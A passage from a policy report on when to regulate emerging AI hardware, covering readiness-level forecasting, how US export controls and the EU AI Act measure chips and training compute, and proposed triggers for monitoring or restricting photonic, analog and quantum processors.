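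The physical work also sets a minimum time. The evidence suggested earlier for levels 6, 7 and 9 includes about six weeks of testing, several months in a working data center and a year of use by customers. If the card also needs three rounds of fabrication at six months each, the work will take about three years in total unless some of it overlaps. The lognormal curve gives a 13 percent chance of arrival in under three years, which is probably too high for this card.

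### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Some long-range forecasts have done better than these wide ranges suggest. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology had reached TRL 8, was on sale, or was in use somewhere in the world, and gave partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

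This result supports forecasts of what will exist much more than forecasts of when. A forecast scored equally well whether the technology appeared in 2001 or 2018, and a single finished system was enough to count. The study also left out forecasts too vague to judge and important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

Forecasts that name a year do much worse. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30 percent of the predicted time. For a ten-year forecast, that means between seven and thirteen years. About 38 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead were correct, compared with only 14 percent of longer ones.

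A forecast that the example card will arrive in ten years would pass Fye's test only 28 percent of the time under the 11-year distribution, even if the card were certain to arrive. With a 40 percent chance of arrival, it would pass 11 percent of the time. Even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would usually be wrong when forced to name one date, so a missed date alone is weak evidence of incompetence or dishonesty.

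Accuracy also depends on what is being forecast. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about vehicles, weapons and armor averaged 0.65. They also cite predictions made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80 percent of those on computers and communications came true, against fewer than half in other fields. Albright, who studied the 1967 predictions, suggested that computers were easier to forecast because their cost and performance had followed steady trends. Photonic and analog chips also process information, but they may be less predictable than digital computers have been, because they have no comparably long record of steady improvement and many of their problems are physical, such as noise, alignment and drift.

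### Updating the dates

A range of dates should change as evidence comes in, including when nothing happens. Suppose *p* is the original chance that the card ever arrives and *F* is the chance that it would have arrived by now if it were going to. If it has not arrived, the remaining chance is

*p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*)

After five years without success, the card's 40 percent chance falls to 32 percent, and after ten years it falls to 20 percent. Five years of waiting is therefore only mild evidence of failure, but a forecaster who pushes the same prediction back five years ignores that evidence.

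Passing a test has a larger effect. Suppose the card reaches TRL 6. The NASA technologies took an average of 7.1 years to go from TRL 6 to TRL 9, with a standard deviation of 5.6 years. If the assessor also raises the estimated chance that the card ever reaches TRL 9 to 60 percent, its chance of getting there is 26 percent within five years and 48 percent within ten. These figures are about twice those at TRL 4, and much of the increase comes from the assessor's judgment that a card is less likely to fail once it has run a whole model.

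## Using ratings to time AI governance decisions

Hardware can matter for one decision years before it matters for another, so officials should start from the decision and work out which readiness rating it requires. The example card's 12 percent chance of reaching TRL 9 within five years is not enough on its own to determine what a government should do.

| Decision | When new hardware starts to matter | Evidence to watch |
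|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A rival country could buy or build enough of it to train or serve a frontier model | TRL, MRL and measured performance |
| Training-compute thresholds | A developer could train a large model on it | A TRL for training, separate from the one for serving |
| Chip tracking | Units leave a factory in quantity | MRL and deliveries |
| Research funding | An affordable test would settle an open question | TRL and the difficulty of the next step |

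Before writing a new rule, officials should check whether the existing ones already cover the hardware.

### How US export controls measure a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the US controls. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Federal Register (2025) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chip makers count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If the two multiplied numbers differ in bit length, the formula uses the longer length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

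In the January 2025 text, a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the strictest category. Between 1,600 and 4,800, the category depends on "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic in square millimeters. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

Newer rules still use TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. In November the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, an exporter needs a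 license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to supply more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. About 570 chips just under the 21,000 limit would reach that threshold.

### Do photonic and analog chips fit the formula?

The table applies the formula to hardware rated earlier, treating each card or package as one chip.

| Device | Operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
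|---|---|---|---|
| Q.ANT's second-generation card | 8 billion | 16 | 0.13 |
| Lightmatter's 2025 processor | 65.5 trillion | 16 | 1,048 |
| Q.ANT's goal for 2028 | 100 trillion | 16, assumed | 1,600 |
| EnCharge's EN100 laptop chip | Over 200 trillion | 8, assumed | Over 1,600 |

Based on these figures, no photonic processor described here reaches the controlled range yet. If one did, officials would have to resolve several questions that matter little for a GPU.

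The controls cover chips with "one or more digital processing units". A note lists neural and in-memory processors as examples, so a digital neuromorphic chip such as Loihi 2 easily fits this definition. A chip that multiplies with light or conductance is harder to classify. Its maker could argue that the multiplying part isn't digital, and the government could reply that the same package contains digital control circuits.

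Bit length is also ambiguous. Lightmatter's processor accepts 16-bit numbers but multiplies them at lower precision. If officials counted 8 bits instead of 16, its TPP would fall from 1,048 to 524.

The formula for performance density divides by chip area, but counts only the area of logic made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced digital chips. An optical chip may have none, which would leave its performance density undefined. This matters only for chips with a total processing performance between 1,600 and 4,800, but Q.ANT's goal for 2028 would put its processor at the bottom of that range.

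Chip tracking has a similar gap. A foundry must presume that certain logic chips with small or non-planar transistors are controlled data-center chips unless it can show otherwise. Optical components don't need either type of transistor, so a foundry could make thousands of optical processors without triggering the presumption.

The United States had to replace such a measure in 2006, when it stopped rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that four government departments found the measure had not kept up with computer architecture. It gave similar ratings to ordinary machines built from cheap microprocessors and to specialized supercomputers of much greater military value.

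### How the EU counts training

The EU's AI Act counts the operations used to train a model, whatever chips performed them. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations face extra duties because the Act presumes that they pose systemic risks. A lower threshold helps define which models are "general-purpose". The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* puts it at 10²³, ten times the figure in an earlier working paper, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025).

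A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold or expecting to, and must document how it estimated the total, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. There are two common ways to make the estimate. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieved. The other starts from the model and usually assumes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, that gives

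6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵

The model-based estimate suits photonic and analog hardware better because it gives the same total whether a GPU or a photonic chip did the multiplying. A developer could still object that multiplying voltages is not a floating-point operation. The Commission could prevent that dispute by counting the operations a digital computer would need for the same training run.

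That definition fails for quantum computers because one operation on a 37-qubit machine could count as a single step or as about 137 billion, the number of amplitudes a conventional computer would have to update to simulate it. Since quantum computers have a frontier TRL of 2, the Commission has time to work on this.

The gap for photonic chips could become important sooner. If Q.ANT met its 2028 goal, 20,000 such processors running at full speed could perform 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. One year of production at the example card's target volume would supply enough processors. No one has demonstrated that speed or shown that the processors can train a large model.

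### Quantum controls written in qubits

The United States already restricts exports of quantum computers, and its rule doesn't mention how ready they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) created the controls in September 2024. The thresholds, as reproduced in Base's *ECCN 4A906*, combine the number of working physical qubits with the error rate of a C-NOT, a basic operation on two qubits:

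| Physical qubits | Controlled if the C-NOT error is at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

A hypothetical rule that controlled every quantum computer at TRL 7 or above would cover Rigetti's 36-qubit machine but miss a laboratory prototype with 2,000 qubits at TRL 4. The actual rule covers the prototype. It probably leaves out Rigetti's machine, because large superconducting processors typically have error rates at least ten times the limit for 36 qubits.

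Drafters have other reasons to prefer technical parameters. An exporter can measure an error rate to determine whether it needs a license, but two competent assessors may disagree about a TRL by a level or more. Allies would also struggle to apply a shared TRL threshold because, as CSIS found, there is no globally recognized assessment. The quantum rule depends on allies' cooperation, since it waives licenses for exports to countries with equivalent controls.

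Parameters also have drawbacks. They create abrupt cutoffs. At an error rate of 0.05 percent, for example, this control covers a 100-qubit computer but not a 99-qubit one. Drafters also have to guess which numbers will matter, and better error correction could make a small machine more powerful than one would expect from the table.

Technology and manufacturing readiness levels help officials decide when to start drafting a rule, but the rule itself should use parameters that an exporter can measure.

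### When acting early is worth the cost

Suppose acting now costs *C*, being unprepared when the hardware arrives would cost *L*, and the chance that it matters before a rule could be ready is *p*. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, so acting is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / *L*

If a new rule would take five years to prepare, including agreement on how to count operations, 12 percent is an upper bound on *p* for the example card under the middle assumptions about its dates. It is an upper bound because the card could reach TRL 9 in time and still not matter, if its factory were too small or GPUs had overtaken it.

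Suppose being unprepared would cost 20 units. Monitoring the card costs 1 unit, so its threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent, and it passes. A full export control costs 5 units in lost sales, paperwork and delayed research, so its threshold is 25 percent, and it fails.

The costs and the loss are invented, and different values could change the answer. The table gives the smallest loss that would justify each action.

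| *p* | Assumption behind it | Monitoring | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Low end of the range, or a rule that takes only two years | 50 | 250 |
| 5% | The factory needs two years after TRL 9 | 20 | 100 |
| 12% | Middle estimate | 8 | 42 |
| 25% | A rule that takes ten years | 4 | 20 |
| 43% | High end of the range | 2 | 12 |

At a loss of 20, monitoring breaks even only once the assessor accounts for the factory, and if rules take ten years, full control breaks even too. People who disagree about the danger of uncounted frontier training will disagree about which action to take. Someone who puts the loss at 150 should support full control even at 5 percent.

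The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If monitoring prevented only half, by giving officials a head start, its threshold would double to 10 percent, and monitoring would barely pass. Full control is also harder to justify once monitoring is in place, because switching to it would cost 4 more units and prevent only the remaining 10 units of loss, so *p* would have to exceed 40 percent instead of 25.

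Officials should also judge the cards together. If five developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of producing hardware that mattered, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Monitoring five developers costs little more than monitoring one, because the same experts can do it. The chance of at least one success would be lower if the developers shared a foundry or had a common problem with precision.

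### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

Supporters of early action can point to the chip controls of October 2022, which took effect quickly. After companies complained, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. This is a strong argument for moving fast once a product is on sale, but a weaker one for the example card, which doesn't work yet and so can't be stockpiled.

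A better reason to start early is that production can be hidden. Foundries keep customers' orders confidential, and the same production lines can make both optical links and photonic processors. A government that began looking only after a public launch might find that thousands of processors had already shipped.

One reason to wait is that regulators might write rules for the wrong device. A rule written today for photonic chips might name lithium niobate or 64 by 64 arrays, and the design that succeeds might use neither. US export controls once had a separate entry for neural-network chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* reports that the government deleted it in 2024 because the performance-based entry for AI chips had made it unnecessary.

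Early rules can also burden people they weren't meant for. In comments on the 2022 controls, one respondent warned that smaller companies would "over-comply" by refusing legitimate sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations. The burden would probably be heavier for a photonics startup with 30 employees than for a GPU maker.

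A government can also reverse its own policy. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, appeared in January 2025. In May, a new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear in the meantime which parts still applied.

Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export. As a compromise, the 2024 rule on quantum technology lets researchers from certain restricted countries keep working with it in the United States if their employers file annual reports. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, these reports give the government the visibility it needs for national security. For hardware at TRL 4 or 5, a reporting duty would protect against hidden production while hindering research much less than a license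 requirement.

### Triggers for action

If developers could declare their own readiness levels, as applicants for EU research grants do, a company could choose whether a regulation applied to it. This report therefore proposes the triggers below, which rely on events that outsiders can observe. All the levels are frontier ratings.

| Level | Observable event | Action |
|---|---|---|
| TRL 3 or below | A laboratory publishes a proof of concept | Review the field once a year |
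| TRL 4 | A real device runs a small but complete network | Start monitoring, settle how to count operations, and fund independent tests |
| TRL 5 | A scaled-down language model runs for hundreds of hours, and outside experts check the data | Require developers to report major tests and large orders |
| TRL 6 and MRL 6 | An independent laboratory confirms results on a whole model, and suppliers build complete cards | Draft a rule, consult researchers and manufacturers, and agree on parameters with allies |
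| TRL 7 and MRL 8 | A data center runs live jobs, and a pilot line meets its yield targets | Bring the rule into force and record who buys the cards |
| TRL 9 and MRL 9 | Customers depend on the cards, and a factory ships hundreds a month | Enforce the rule and revise its thresholds every year |

At TRL 4, the example card warrants monitoring under both the table and the calculation. At TRL 6, its chance of reaching TRL 9 within five years would be 26 percent, just above the threshold for full control. But if the factory needed two more years, the chance of full production within five years would be only about 11 percent. Restrictions in the table therefore also depend on the MRL.

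A trigger should apply only if the hardware performs well enough to matter. A photonic card that took 25 seconds to produce each token would not justify an export control, however reliable it was. From TRL 6 on, officials should ask for an independent measurement of the hardware's cost and energy per token, compared with those of a current GPU.

Triggers should also work in reverse. If a developer cancels its pilot line, or a card stays at the same level for several years, officials can drop the reporting duty and move their experts to other work.

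### Who should assess, and how often

The January 2026 export rule offers a model for testing. It requires a laboratory to confirm the chips' performance before they go to China. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It also chooses which chips from a batch to test, so the exporter can't submit only its best ones.

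A laboratory can confirm speed and memory bandwidth but not a complete readiness rating, which also depends on software, lifetime and production. To assess complete ratings, a government could appoint a standing team with experts in optics, analog circuits, AI models and chip packaging. DARPA already gives other US agencies independent findings on quantum developers, which the team could use instead of repeating the work.

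Ratings can go out of date within months, so the team could review hardware at TRL 5 or above every three months and everything else once a year. An event such as a large order or a published test of a whole model should prompt a review within weeks.

Once a rating has legal consequences, developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate it. A startup that tells investors its card is at TRL 8 may tell regulators it is at TRL 5. The weakest-part rule makes understating easy, because the startup could keep its official rating at 4 by never publishing a test of its compiler. Assessors should therefore treat large deliveries as a trigger regardless of TRL, and compare what a company submits to them with what it tells investors and customers.

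When officials calculate TPP, they guard against this kind of double message by assuming that a chip's speed is the highest value its maker claims in a manual or brochure, so exaggerated advertising can bring a product under control. A readiness assessment could likewise start from the developer's highest public claim and leave it to the developer to show that the true level is lower. Competitors may also want a rival's hardware rated high enough to be restricted, so the team should accept only evidence from them that it can check.

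Honest assessors will still disagree about ratings. If they differ by a level, officials can use the higher rating to decide when to start cheap, reversible steps such as monitoring, and the lower one to decide when to restrict sales.
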